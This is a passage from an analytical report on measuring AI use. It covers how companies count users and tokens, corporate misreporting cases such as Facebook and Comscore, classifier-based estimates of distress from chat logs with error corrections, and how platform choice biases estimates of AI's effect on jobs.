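| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app, monthly users | 650m | 750m+ | not stated | 950m | 1bn+ |
| API tokens per minute | 7bn | 10bn+ | 16bn | 22bn | nearly 32bn |

In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet reported token counts but not the number of Gemini users. There may be an innocent reason, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company has left out a number because the quarter was bad. If a company reports a number only in good quarters, its growth will look steadier than it is.

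Some published comparisons are too vague to check. OpenAI wrote in the same early 2026 announcement that total time spent on ChatGPT was four times that of the next largest AI app "and 4x all others combined". If both multiples are exact and "all others" includes the next largest app, people would have spent no time on the remaining apps. The multiples may be rounded, or "all others" may exclude the next largest app.

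Wan and colleagues found that the average transparency score of the AI companies they assessed fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. It added questions about usage data and other subjects, and it included new companies, such as xAI, that scored very low. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. The researchers do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque subjects.

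### Facebook's viewing times and Comscore's accounts

In September 2016 Facebook admitted to advertisers that for two years it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos on its site. It had divided total viewing time by the number of people who watched for at least three seconds instead of the number who started a video, so the average left out everyone who scrolled straight past.

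Suppose 100 people start a video, 60 of them last three seconds, and all 100 together watch for 600 seconds. The correct average is 6 seconds, but Facebook's method gives 10, which is 67% too high. In general:

published average ÷ correct average = people who started ÷ people who watched for three seconds

Facebook told the advertising group Publicis that the overstatement was probably between 60% and 80%. By this formula, 38% to 44% of viewers left within three seconds. Advertisers who sued the company alleged an overstatement of 150% to 900%, which would mean that 60% to 90% left. Only Facebook had the number of people who started each video, so its customers could not calculate the error themselves. The plaintiffs also alleged that Facebook had known about the problem for more than a year. Facebook settled for $40 million in 2019 without admitting wrongdoing, and maintained that the error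 had not affected what it charged.

Errors like this can favour the company even if nobody has falsified anything. Suppose that mistakes are equally likely to raise or lower a published figure, but that staff take a month to find the ones that lower it and a year to find the ones that raise it. At any given time, 12 out of 13 uncorrected mistakes will then favour the company. In 2022 Twitter disclosed an error in the same direction. For three years, when a user with several linked accounts did something on one of them, it had counted all of them as active, which inflated its daily users by up to 1.9 million, or just under 1%.

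The Comscore case involved deliberate deception. In September 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Comscore and its former chief executive, Serge Matta, with overstating revenue by about $50 million between 2014 and 2016. Comscore swapped data with other companies without either side paying cash, and booked revenue based on inflated values for the data it provided. This let it beat analysts' revenue forecasts in seven consecutive quarters. The SEC also found that Comscore and Matta misled investors about the company's customer base and its main product. Comscore paid a $5 million penalty and Matta paid $700,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

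The SEC's case against Comscore is good evidence that pressure to show steady growth can corrupt the figures a company gives investors, even at a company whose business is measurement. It is not direct evidence about usage counts, because the SEC did not accuse Comscore of inventing website audiences. The case also shows that a regulator with the power to demand documents can check such figures by comparing them with the underlying transactions. Advertisers, by contrast, had to go to court to seek the records behind Facebook's viewing times.

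### The case for company figures

Despite these problems, company records are often the best evidence available. They cover people who would never join a panel or answer a survey, and they include use on phone apps. If a company keeps its definition the same, its count should show a change in use sooner and more precisely than any sample could.

Listed companies also face penalties for misleading investors, and this has led to better disclosure elsewhere. In its annual report for 2019, Facebook defined a monthly active user and estimated that about 11% of its 2.5 billion were duplicate accounts and another 5% were false. Readers could subtract roughly 400 million accounts to get closer to the number of people. Facebook made these estimates itself by reviewing samples of accounts, but they are more informative than the total alone. In January 2020, four months after the Comscore case, the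 SEC issued guidance asking listed companies to define the performance measures they publish, explain how they calculate them and disclose any changes in method.

The protection is limited. Investors can sue over a false statement that would have mattered to their decision, but a count based on a flattering definition is not false if the company discloses the definition, and a claim that uses a vague word such as "reach" is hard to disprove. Accountants audit a company's financial statements but normally not its user counts. Regulators don't vouch for the figures. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and the cover has the standard warning that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

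Investors and people who monitor risk also care about different things. According to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, the filing reports 11,900 customers worth more than $100,000 each and an average of under $75 a month for each user of Anthropic's business product who does not write code. These figures are useful for judging the business. But a "customer" can be a small software firm or a company like Deloitte, which has bought Claude for 470,000 employees, so the number of customers is a poor measure of how many people use the model.

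### Customers of customers

AI providers' user counts leave out many people who use AI through another company's product. When a bank builds a customer service assistant on Claude through an API, Anthropic can see the requests and charge for the tokens, but it may not know how many people use the assistant. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*, a paper on regulating AI models in use, that software often generates API requests in large numbers, which makes it harder to identify who is behind them than to identify a large customer renting computers to train a model.

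Providers usually report API use in tokens. OpenAI's API handled 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and more than 15 billion in early 2026. Over the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 800 million to 900 million, so API use probably grew much faster than chatbot use.

We can learn little about usage from a token total alone. Google's API figure of nearly 32 billion tokens a minute is about 46 trillion a day. That would be 92 billion requests a day, or about 11 for every person on Earth, if every request were a short exchange of 500 tokens, but only 92 million if every request were an agent task of 500,000 tokens. The true mix is somewhere in between, and short exchanges carry very different risks from agent tasks.

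One piece of work can also involve several providers. Costa describes Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers and sends different tasks to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A lawyer who uses Harvey may add tokens to all three companies' totals without being counted as a user by any of them. Adding up providers' business customers, by contrast, counts some companies more than once, because 81% of very large companies in a January 2026 survey used at least three families of models.

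Two AI companies with identical use could also report different revenue because they count sales through resellers differently. Companies can buy Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, and Anthropic reports these sales gross, meaning at the full price the customer pays. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud provider keeps $20, gross reporting gives $100 of revenue and net reporting gives $80.

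Routing services show outsiders some API traffic. OpenRouter, the best known, lets developers reach models from many companies through one connection and publishes how many tokens each model handles. Its figures cover several providers on the same basis, which no provider's own figures do. But its customers are mainly developers who want to compare models or switch between them. A bank that contracts directly with a provider does not appear in its data, and a temporary free offer can push a model up the rankings. The data can show that developers are trying a new model, but not the model's share of all API use.

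### What companies spend

Card payments and invoices show purchases that no provider's user count includes, but they measure money. Costa compares several estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions among businesses:

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of business spending on language models, 2025 | 27% | 40% | Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic |
| Large companies with its models in regular use, January 2026 | 78% | 44% | Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI |
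| Companies in a panel of about 1,000 that use it | near 85% | near 55% | An independent data firm |

Each investor's figures favour the company it has backed, which is a reason for caution. But the first two rows need not conflict, because Anthropic could have fewer business customers who each spend more. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to data from Ramp. However, a firm that buys Claude through Amazon may show up in those data only as paying for cloud computing.

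Spending can also understate use when prices are low or falling. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy ChatGPT and Claude for $1 per agency, and Gemini for $0.47. At those prices, an agency with 100,000 employees could use AI all day and add almost nothing to spending data. Falling costs have a similar effect over time. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If a customer switched and its spending then rose by 20%, the number of tasks would have about doubled, because 1.2 ÷ 0.6 = 2.

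### Agents

User counts are a particularly poor guide to what AI agents do. A programmer who leaves a thousand agents editing files and sending emails all night still counts as one weekly user. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had over 2 million weekly users in early 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many actions Codex took or how many of them could have done damage.

Providers could count tasks or individual actions, such as changing a file or making a purchase. Outsiders mostly have to rely on tokens, and these can grow much faster than the work. At each step, an agent typically sends the model the whole history of the task so far. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to that history, a task of n steps requires the model to read:

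1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 500 × n × (n + 1) tokens

Ten steps take 55,000 tokens and a hundred steps take 5.05 million, so ten times as many actions produce a token count about 92 times as high. Providers often charge less for text that the model has already read, so spending rises less steeply, but a total of tokens processed may still count that text every time the model rereads it.

Token counts also go up when an agent fails and tries again. Suppose one model uses 100,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time, while another uses 200,000 and succeeds four times in five. The first needs an average of 400,000 tokens per completed task and the second needs 250,000. If everyone switched from the first model to the second, token use would fall by more than a third for the same amount of work. A drop in tokens could therefore mean that agents have become more reliable, even if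 people use them just as much.

### Models inside the company

AI companies also use their own models to write code, run experiments and monitor other AI systems, sometimes before the public has access to those models. Counts of customers or billed tokens may leave out this use. It matters for risk because an internal agent may have access to the company's systems, and an accident could happen while the model officially has no users.

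Outsiders know little about a company's internal AI use beyond what the company chooses to disclose. Alphabet reported that its shared AI research costs rose 71% to $7.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but larger training runs or higher salaries can raise that total without any increase in internal use. Laws have not solved this problem. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act covers models used inside a company, with only narrow exceptions, but that nobody has worked out in detail how its obligations would apply to individual requests to a model. A company could log its agents' tasks and permissions much as it logs customers' requests, and those records would be far more useful than any estimate based on spending.

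### Models on private machines

Nobody has a complete record of how much people use open-weight models. Hosting companies see the requests they handle, and OpenRouter publishes data on some of that traffic, but neither can see a model running on a laptop. This omission is serious for risk monitoring because people who want to avoid a provider's safety checks have good reason to run a model on their own hardware.

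Downloads are the usual substitute for usage data on open-weight models. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing these models, counts a download whenever a computer requests certain model files. A company whose servers fetch a model at every restart could generate 10,000 downloads a month for one application, while another could download it once, copy it to 1,000 machines and serve a million people. Developers also publish modified and compressed copies under other names, so the original model's page may show only part of the total.

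A rise in downloads is reasonable evidence of interest in a model, but it does not show whether anyone kept using the model after the first day. Downloads could also jump because one popular program started fetching the model automatically. Researchers could survey people about whether they run models on their own machines, but those with something to hide are unlikely to say so.

### Why a token is not a standard unit

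Each AI developer decides how its models split text into tokens, so a long word may be one token for one model and three for another. This makes token counts harder to compare across developers than kilowatt-hours, since a kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy whoever supplies it.

Suppose two models summarise the same document equally well:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the document and instructions | 1,000 | 1,300 |
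| Tokens of reasoning before the answer | 0 | 4,000 |
| Tokens in the answer | 300 | 390 |
| Total | 1,300 | 5,690 |

Model B uses more than four times as many tokens as Model A for the same result. Only 390 of the extra tokens come from the difference in how the two models split text, and the rest are reasoning that the user may never see. If half of Model A's users switched to Model B, total tokens would rise by 169% while the number of documents summarised stayed the same.

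Researchers can correct fairly easily for differences in how models split written language into tokens by running the same passages through both models and comparing the counts. Reasoning tokens are harder to correct for because their number varies with the question and with settings the customer can change. Images and sound are also a problem because developers use different rules to convert them into tokens. A new model from the same company can change all of these at once, so the company's token count can jump on release day even if people are asking for the same things as the day before.

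## Estimating rare and risky uses from conversation logs

Counts of accounts or tokens show how much people use a chatbot but not what they use it for. To find that out, a company has to analyse its conversation logs, the stored records of what users typed and what the system answered. There are too many conversations for staff to read, and many are private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found that about 10% of a sample of conversations with Anthropic's Claude contained details that could identify a person or a specific group. AI companies therefore have language models read the conversations, and publish only totals. This works well for common uses such as writing and programming, but for rare ones, such as conversations about suicide, the model's mistakes can outnumber the real cases.

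### From chats to totals

Anthropic's Clio system groups similar conversations without a predefined list of topics, while OpenAI uses fixed categories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) applied these categories to a large sample of chats, and OpenAI has since used them in Signals, a regularly updated dataset.

Both methods start with a random sample. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the ChatGPT study used 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, all from adults logged in to consumer plans. (OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the sample as 1.5 million conversations, but that figure is probably the number of messages.) Tamkin and colleagues took 1 million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans over eight days in October 2024, excluding business customers and all API use.

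Researchers can sample either conversations or messages, and the choice affects the results. The ChatGPT study picked conversations at random and then messages within them. Signals samples from all messages equally, which gives long conversations more weight, and OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* warns that the reported shares differ somewhat as a result. The difference could be large for rare uses. Suppose 990 of 1,000 conversations have four messages each, and the other ten are companionship conversations with 100 messages each. Companionship then makes up 1% of conversations but about 20% of messages.

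Next, OpenAI uses a language model to remove names and other personal details from the text, and separates the text from the user's account. Another model labels each message. For Signals, this model receives the message and up to ten earlier ones, each cut off at 5,000 characters. David Deming, a co-author of the ChatGPT study, explains on the blog Forklightning that a single message often lacks context, while some people keep one conversation going indefinitely and switch between subjects. The model chooses from 24 topics, and separately labels whether the message is related to work and whether the user is asking for information, requesting a task or just expressing something.

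Clio first uses a model to describe what the user wanted in each conversation, in at most two sentences and without anything that could identify a person. Another program converts each description into 768 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts the descriptions into groups. It places a chosen number of centres among the descriptions, assigns each description to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A stronger model names each group by comparing 50 descriptions from inside it with 50 similar ones from outside. Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49 in 2024.

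Small groups could still reveal someone's identity, so Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives a minimum of 50 chats as an example. Another model then audits the remaining descriptions and removes any with private details. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw chats contained private details, compared with 1.5% of the two-sentence descriptions, and the auditing model found none in the group descriptions. Similarly, when researchers in the ChatGPT study linked messages to users' occupations, they could see results only for groups of at least 100 people, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

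A minimum cluster size protects privacy by hiding rare behaviour. A use that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 would produce only about ten conversations in a sample of a million, so a minimum of 50 would hide it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot find rare events such as a single case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic used this method to find a network of accounts generating keywords for search-engine spam, although no single conversation had broken its rules. Clio's published results are therefore less detailed than those Anthropic uses internally.

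Before publishing Signals, OpenAI also adds random noise to the totals, a technique called differential privacy. According to OpenAI's guide to the data, the strength of the protection, ε, is 2. Adding or removing any one message can then change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions. The guarantee covers single messages rather than everything a person has written. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the guide's formula gives noise of only two or three messages per count, out of 100,000 sampled each month. Sampling error is larger, since a category with 0.05% of messages would have about 50 in the sample, and chance alone could move that number by 28% either way.

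OpenAI does not publish totals for categories that rare. It merges the 24 topics into seven, which groups "relationships and personal reflection" with greetings and role-playing games, so outsiders can't use Signals to track companionship over time.

The choice of which conversations to classify can also make two companies' results appear to conflict. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work, found that users increasingly handed whole tasks to the model. The ChatGPT study found that requests to carry out tasks made up a shrinking share of messages. Deming points out that the Index covers only conversations that match a job task, while the ChatGPT study covers everything, and that the instructions to the classifying models also differ. Both findings could be true of the same chatbot. For example, if delegation rises from 30% to 40% of work conversations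 while work falls from 50% to 30% of all conversations, delegated work falls from 15% to 12% of the total.

### How accurate the labels are

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, with little difference between languages. On another 19,488 invented conversations about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attributed part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to engage with these subjects, which affected both the sorting and the quality of the test conversations. Staff also read 200 real conversations, half of them flagged as potentially harmful, and judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate. When a long conversation covered several topics, the summary sometimes left some out and tended to keep the most harmful one, which would inflate the measured share of harmful use.

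An accuracy of 94% is good enough for common topics, but not for rare ones. If the other 6% of conversations were spread evenly over the 19 wrong topics, each topic would receive about 0.3% of all conversations by mistake. That hardly matters for a topic with a true share of 5%, but for one with a true share of 0.15%, misclassified conversations would outnumber correctly classified ones by more than two to one.

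OpenAI's test was much smaller. Harvard reports that no member of the ChatGPT study's research team saw any user's messages, so the researchers could not check the model's labels on the real data. Instead, they compared its labels with human ones on WildChat, a public collection of chats that users of another chatbot had agreed to share. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* objects that the test used only 149 conversations and that the human labellers often disagreed with each other. A sample of 149 is enough to check whether a model recognises writing or programming. But if 0.15% of conversations involve suicidal planning, the sample has only a one in five chance of including even one. Even if the model labelled all 149 correctly, its error rate could still be as high as 2%, which is 13 times that 0.15%.

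WildChat's users may also differ from ChatGPT's. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, they found many requests to write prompts for an image generator, a task that was not among Claude's main uses. A classifier that does well on one mix of conversations can do worse on another.

### Published estimates of distress and attachment

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious mental distress, in three categories. The last column of the table applies the report's percentages to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported that month.

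| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show signs of more than one problem. The suicide percentage for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the percentage for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts more generally.

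The shares of messages are lower because even people in distress send many messages about other things. ChatGPT users sent an average of about 26 messages a week in mid-2025. At that rate, 10,000 users send 260,000 messages a week, of which 0.03%, or about 78, show emotional attachment. About 15 of those users are in that category, so they send an average of about five such messages each. This average is rough because the published percentages are rounded, and a few people may send most of these messages.

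A share of users is better for estimating how many people need help, and a share of messages is better for estimating how often the model has to respond well. Neither shows how many people are affected over a year. If the same 0.15% of a stable user base had suicidal conversations every week, the yearly figure would also be 0.15%. If no one had them in more than one week, it would be 7.8%.

Deming's 1.9% for "relationships and personal reflection" is also a share of messages, and covers everyday matters such as an argument with a partner. Deming contrasts it with a *Harvard Business Review* article that ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. That article relied on posts in online forums, where people are probably more likely to describe a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than one that corrected their grammar. The 1.9% is much better evidence of what people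 do with ChatGPT, but it doesn't show how many people use it for companionship. It also doesn't cover services built for that purpose, such as Character.AI.

### Correcting for classifier error

Epidemiologists have long had to estimate how common a disease is from a test that makes mistakes, and their correction also works for conversations. It needs two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. As with survey answers about rare uses, the observed rate is the real cases caught plus the false alarms:

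observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true prevalence, meaning the share of users or conversations that really belong to the category, gives:

true prevalence = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 0.15% of users actually have conversations about suicidal planning, and the classifier catches 80% of them. The next table shows the classifier's expected results for a million users.

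| Specificity | Real cases flagged | Others flagged by mistake | Observed rate | Flagged users who are real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 1,200 | 100 | 0.13% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 1,200 | about 1,000 | 0.22% | 55% |
| 99.5% | 1,200 | about 5,000 | 0.62% | 19% |

At a specificity of 99.5%, the classifier wrongly flags only one ordinary user in 200, yet its estimate is four times the true rate. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The company wrote that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases.

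OpenAI did not report either error rate in its announcement, or whether it corrected for them, so the true rate is much less certain than a figure like 0.15% suggests. If 0.15% was the raw share of flagged users and sensitivity was 80%, a specificity of 99.99% would put the true rate at about 0.175%, or 1.4 million people a week. A specificity of 99.9% would put it at 0.063%, or half a million people, and 99.85% would put it at zero, because false alarms alone would produce the observed rate.

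Counting users is even harder if the classifier checks one message at a time. If it wrongly flags one ordinary message in 10,000, someone who sends 26 messages a week has a 0.26% chance of at least one false flag that week, which is above 0.15%. Someone who sends 500 has a chance of nearly 5%. Unless the company requires several flags or checks the whole conversation, heavy users will appear more distressed than light users even if they are not.

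Measuring the error rates takes a great deal of human reading. To estimate a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value, reviewers would need to check nearly 400,000 ordinary conversations. An easier method is to have experts read a sample of the flagged ones and use a different form of the correction:

true prevalence = observed × share of flagged cases that are real ÷ sensitivity

For the middle row of the table, this gives 0.22% × 55% ÷ 80% = 0.15%. Reviewers could measure the 55% to within about three percentage points by reading 1,000 flagged cases. Sensitivity is harder to measure because the missed cases are scattered among the unflagged users. In the example, the classifier misses 300 people in a million, so reviewers would find only about three if they checked 10,000 unflagged users at random. They could focus on users the classifier nearly flagged, but would then overlook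 the missed cases it had rated as harmless.

The experts may also disagree. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's responses in mental-health conversations for OpenAI, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. They were assessing responses, not users, but judging whether a user's messages show suicidal intent is unlikely to be much easier.

### When a new classifier looks like a trend

Companies keep changing their classifiers, and a small change can look like a change in users' behaviour. The classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity produces a figure of 0.22%. If an update lowers its specificity to 99.8%, the figure will rise by 45%, to 0.32%, even though users are behaving as before. A real doubling of suicidal conversations would have raised the original figure by 55%. Readers who see only the published figures could not tell which of the two had happened.

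Companies have good reasons to make such changes. OpenAI explained in *Helping people when they need it most* that some harmful content had got through because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that the company was adjusting the thresholds. That classifier blocks content and may not be the one behind the October estimates, but lowering the threshold on either would produce more flags. OpenAI also warned that its later mental-health figures might not be directly comparable with earlier ones, because its definitions and methods were still developing.

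The error rate can change even if the classifier stays the same. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with job applications, computer security questions, and combat statistics for *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters. A wave of layoffs or a popular new edition of the game could therefore raise the number of flags. The classifiers also missed conversations, flagging only 31% of those in a group that Clio described as unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. If such role-play became more popular, the measured rate of harmful use would rise by less than the real one.

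A company can separate the two kinds of change by running the old and new classifiers on the same conversations and publishing both results. Lin and colleagues describe a similar problem in California's data on self-driving cars, where comparisons between years have to account for new rules that changed what companies report. Signals had reached version 3.0 by October 2026, so researchers who combine its releases should check that the method stayed the same. A fixed set of conversations labelled by experts would also help, although it would slowly go out of date as people found new ways to use chatbots.

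### People and intentions the logs miss

Even a perfect classifier can count only the conversations it receives. For the first release of Signals, OpenAI excluded users who had opted out of training on their messages, users who gave an age under 18, deleted conversations, and accounts it had deactivated or banned. Each exclusion is reasonable on privacy or legal grounds, or because the data no longer exist, but together they remove many of the people who matter most for risk monitoring. Banned accounts, for example, presumably include much of the worst misuse.

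As with tracking panels, people in distress may be more likely to opt out or to delete a conversation. If exclusions remove 10% of users in general but 40% of those who discuss suicide, a true rate of 0.15% will be measured as 0.10%. OpenAI said its October estimates covered current "production traffic" but did not specify whether the same exclusions applied. The latest edition of Signals also leaves out business accounts and the coding agent Codex, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), so it can't be used to measure accidents caused by agents.

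Some users hide their intent. A person planning an overdose may claim to be asking about doses for a novel, and a real novelist may ask the same question. Tamkin and colleagues note that Clio cannot determine a user's intent, and that someone can split a harmful project across several companies' models so that no single request looks suspicious. OpenAI has acknowledged that signs of risk can be subtle and spread over many messages. A classifier given only the last ten messages, like the one for Signals, would miss a crisis that becomes clear only over fifty. Giving it the whole history would help, but would also mean analysing more of each person's private life.

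### Privacy and verification

Outsiders can download the totals in Signals and try OpenAI's published classifier instructions on public chats. But because they cannot run those instructions on the original logs, they cannot check the totals or see how a different definition would have changed them.

There is a strong case for keeping the logs closed. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes, and removing names does not always make these conversations anonymous. If users feared that researchers or officials might read their chats, the most distressed might stop asking for help, which would make the data less representative. Reading disturbing conversations can also harm reviewers. Some secrecy about methods makes sense too. Anthropic, for example, does not reveal how many groups Clio creates, because people planning coordinated abuse could use the number to work out how much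 activity would go unnoticed.

The argument for verifying these estimates is that the companies may be held responsible for the problem they are measuring. OpenAI published its estimates alongside a claim that it had cut unsatisfactory responses in these conversations by 65% to 80%. Both the estimates and the claimed reduction depend on OpenAI's own definitions and classifiers. Lin and colleagues argue that an evaluation can be valid even when the operator is involved, but that the operator should disclose its definitions and assumptions and allow independent replication where feasible.

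Privacy is a much stronger reason to keep logs closed than to withhold error rates. A company could release its classifier's sensitivity and specificity, the number of conversations that experts checked, and the date of every change to the classifier without revealing users' words. Readers could then apply the correction themselves. They would still have to trust the company's measurement of its own errors, unless an auditor could test the classifier on real conversations inside the company's systems. Releasing synthetic test conversations, like those Anthropic used for Clio, would let outsiders compare companies' classifiers, but people in a crisis may not write like the users in model-generated conversations.

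## Combining sources to estimate AI's effects on society

Surveys can estimate how many people use AI, and conversation logs can show what one product's users do with it. To estimate AI's effects on jobs or health, researchers have to combine these sources with data on everyone else. This is difficult because one provider's users are not a cross-section of the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that work typical of computer and mathematical jobs made up 32% of consumer conversations with Claude in February 2026 and 52% of businesses' use of it through the API, although those jobs make up 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation accounts for 8.8% of employment but only 0.7% of consumer conversations.

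### How the choice of platform changes estimates of job losses

Economists who study AI and jobs often score each occupation by how much of its work AI could do or help with. They call this occupational exposure, which is a different thing from the exposure in an incident rate. Two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, built such a score from ratings of how well language models suit each task and from how often the tasks appear in Claude conversations. An occupation can therefore score highly because AI suits its work or because its work often turns up on Claude. Yin and Ogut separate the two:

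measured score = representation × true occupational exposure + task selection + random error

Representation is an occupation's share of chatbot conversations divided by its share of employment. It is 9.5 for computer and mathematical jobs and 0.08 for food preparation. Task selection arises when people use the chatbot for only certain parts of their job. Nobody can calculate task selection yet, because no representative survey records how much time workers spend on each of the task categories that the log studies use.

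Yin and Ogut tested how much the platform matters by repeating one analysis and changing only the score. They used 13.1 million records of American workers from 2015 to 2024 to compare how employment changed after 2022 in occupations with higher and lower scores. The table shows the employment change associated with a score one standard deviation higher.

| Source of the score | Change in employment, percentage points |
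|---|---|
| Claude consumer conversations, December 2024 | −0.12 |
| Claude consumer conversations, August 2025 | −0.16 |
| Claude consumer conversations, February 2026 | −0.22 |
| Claude API use, February 2026 | −0.15 |
| Microsoft Copilot | −0.19 |
| Massenkoff and McCrory's score | −0.14 |
| Microsoft Copilot, reweighted to the workforce | −0.11 |
| Massenkoff and McCrory's score, reweighted to the workforce | −0.01 |

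Without reweighting, the largest estimate is 1.9 times the smallest, and the date of the Claude conversations alone accounts for nearly all of that range. The direction of the trend is not reliable, though. When the researchers combined each batch of conversations with the task ratings, the estimated job loss shrank from 0.11 points with the first batch to 0.08 with the last. They also emphasise that consumer and business use of Claude give effects with opposite signs, but this happens only with the combined score, and the positive estimates for business use are all small enough to be due to chance.

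Reweighting removed 93% of the estimated effect for Massenkoff and McCrory's score and 42% for Copilot's, whose users more closely resemble the workforce. Massenkoff and McCrory had also reported that occupations scoring one standard deviation higher had 0.70 percentage points less job growth in government projections for 2024 to 2034. Reweighting reduced that gap to 0.38 points. With Copilot's data in place of Claude's, higher-scoring occupations had 1.50 points less growth. With ChatGPT's data they had 1.74 points more, and with workers' own reports of AI use, 1.67 points more. The ChatGPT comparison is rough because its public data divide workers into only five broad groups. Even so, the estimate is unreliable because its sign depends on which company supplied the logs.

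These results are good evidence that published estimates depend on the platform, but weaker evidence that the reweighted estimates are right. The Claude data match each conversation to a task, not to the user's actual job, so a marketing manager who asks for a short program adds to the programmers' share. An occupation's measured representation therefore reflects both who uses Claude and what they ask for. Random error in a score also pulls estimates towards zero, so an effect may disappear after reweighting just because the new score is noisier. For six of the ten scores that Yin and Ogut tested, employment in high- and low-scoring occupations was also already diverging before 2022.

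Reweighting also changes what the score measures. Statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries are near the top of the original ranking, while customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers lead the reweighted one, partly because those occupations employ so many people. The new ranking may show where many affected workers are, but it is not evidence that AI can do more of a cashier's job than an actuary's. The choice of ranking could matter for policy. In a simulation of a $10 billion retraining fund, using the original ranking sent $3.87 billion to well-paid occupations in which most workers have degrees, and reweighting moved that money towards middle-wage jobs.

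Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as the ends of a range that contains the true effect, a loss of 0.01 to 0.14 points. This is valid only if task selection distorts the estimate in the same direction as representation does. They acknowledge that this assumption cannot be tested with current data.

### Reweighting a sample to the population

The usual form of reweighting takes the rate in each group and adds the groups up in their true proportions:

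population rate = Σ (group's population share × rate observed in the group)

Suppose 10% of a country's workers are programmers and 90% are cooks, and researchers want to know what share of workers hand whole tasks to AI. Their sample of one chatbot's users has 800 programmers and 200 cooks. In the sample, 60% of the programmers and 10% of the cooks hand over whole tasks, which makes 50% overall. Weighting each occupation by its share of the country's workers gives 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%.

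That is closer to the truth but still much too high, because everyone in the sample uses a chatbot and most cooks do not. In late 2024, the Real-Time Population Survey found that 48% of computer and mathematical workers had used generative AI at work in the past month, compared with 12% in a group of occupations that includes food preparation. If those rates applied here, and other chatbots' users behaved like the ones in the sample, the true figure would be:

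0.1 × 48% × 60% + 0.9 × 12% × 10% ≈ 4%

Most of the error that remains after reweighting comes from the cooks. Each cook in the sample counts 36 times as much as a programmer, so the 20 cooks who hand over whole tasks account for 9 of the 15 percentage points.

Multiplying a survey's adoption rate by the rate of a behaviour in a chatbot's logs corrects for people who do not use AI. Nielsen similarly combines device data on how many sets are tuned to a programme with panel data on how many people watch each set. But the correction fails if the chatbot's users differ from other AI users in the same job. A programmer who pays for a coding agent probably hands over more work than one who occasionally asks a free chatbot a question. Dividing the sample more finely, by age or income for example, helps only if those characteristics explain why people chose the product.

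### Estimating how many users both sources miss

Surveys miss users who forget or hide what they did, and logs miss people who use other products. If researchers can match individuals across the two sources, they can use the overlap to estimate how many users neither source found. Ecologists count fish this way, by tagging one catch, releasing it and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in the next. The formula is:

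N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

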